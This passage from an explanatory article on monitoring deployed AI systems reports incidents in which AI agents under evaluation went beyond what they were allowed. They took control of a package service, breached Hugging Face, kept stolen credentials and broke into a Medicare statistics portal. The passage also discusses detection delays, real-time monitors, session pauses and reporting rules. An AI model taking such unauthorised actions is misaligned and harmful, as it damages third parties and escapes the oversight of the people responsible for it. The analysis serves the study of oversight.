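| 5 July | Agents had overloaded a service that supplies software packages | Found that they had taken control of it, shut it down and blocked the known routes. Evaluations resumed on 7 July |
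| 19 July | Unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | Investigated, and found evidence on 20 July that linked its agents to the attack |

The alert of 19 July came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI connected the two after its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' stored files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack itself but did not know who was responsible.

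In this case the software raised alerts before the attack, but the people who received them did not see how serious the situation was. We can't judge them fairly in hindsight without knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI later ran the review system from its products on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. That test doesn't show how often the system would flag harmless work.

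In the second case an agent had to research medical spending and broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It reached non-public files, although OpenAI found no evidence that it saw patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Period in 2026 | Length | What happened |
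|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | 55 days | OpenAI had recorded the incident by the end of this period, after a review of old agent runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI investigated, then emailed the agency that runs the portal |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 days | The agency found the email, confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline |

OpenAI said the gap between discovery and notification arose because it needed to validate and investigate the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it is better to inform people even with partial information.

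The delay can be much shorter when software checks agents while they work. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time when it tests them during training, with an alarm for unintended internet use. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let the company warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. One case doesn't show how many intrusions the new alarm misses.

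A useful claim about monitoring has to include a time and a probability, as in "We would detect a doubling of the error rate within two days, with 80% probability." The time should also include the delay between a score crossing the alert threshold and someone acting on it.

### When the action cannot be undone

Monitoring after release cannot prevent the first irreversible mistake, but it can limit how many follow. The faulty server makes about 13 more wrong decisions a day than a normal one. If the shop takes 18 days to find it, the server will have made about 230 extra mistakes, compared with about 13 if it takes one day. An agent can do far more in the same time. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face involved tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend.

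The monitor can also interrupt an agent partway through a task. IT Brief New Zealand describes OpenAI monitoring tools that can pause a long session so that the user can review what happened and decide whether the model should continue. A pause can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email, but it may prevent further ones.

The shop can also make its refunds reversible for a while. If it holds each refund for 24 hours before sending the money, it can cancel any wrong payment it discovers in that time. The hold has to last longer than it takes to detect the fault. A 24-hour hold would recover almost nothing from a fault that takes 18 days to find, and customers would not accept an 18-day wait.

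Late detection can help other people even when it can't reverse the damage. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The email was late, but it led the agency to take a vulnerable portal offline. If a single action could cause a catastrophe, though, only a control that acts beforehand is useful.

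### Official guidance

Few official instructions exist for monitoring AI systems after release. The NIST report by Rao and colleagues, published in March 2026, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure runs reliably, how people interact with it, whether it resists attacks and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society. Its main contribution is a list of unsolved problems, including the lack of trusted guidelines for monitoring. It doesn't prescribe tests or thresholds.

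The shop faces some of these problems. Labels are often late, expensive or unavailable. Organisations struggle to decide what normal performance looks like and how large a change should trigger a review. One workshop participant said it was unclear what the plan is once somebody detects an anomaly, and a similar problem occurred at OpenAI on 27 June.

The European Union's AI Act is more demanding. When its rules for high-risk systems take effect, providers will have to collect and analyse data about a system's performance throughout its life and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. A deadline like that could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record of the Medicare breach and its email. It would not have shortened the 55 days before that, because the deadline is counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident.

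### The cost of labels and records

At five minutes per decision, the 184,000 reviews in the server example would take more than 15,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. The shop also needs labels to change the assistant while it is in use and to judge whether the change helped, and *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) counts both uses against a single budget. If the shop uses all its reviews to find a repair, it has none left to test the repaired assistant.

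Searching old records can cost even more. OpenAI said it was spending over US$500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised processors to search roughly 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents. Few companies could afford that, so most will have to decide in advance which records to examine.

Monitoring also requires a person or program to examine what customers send. A refund request may mention an illness, and a photo of a broken vase may show the inside of someone's home. Removing names only partly protects privacy. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, times and details of activity can identify a person even when the record contains no name.

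The shop could protect its customers by deleting all such records after 30 days. But if it took as long to notice a problem as OpenAI took to notice the Medicare breach, it would have deleted the evidence more than three weeks before anyone looked for it.
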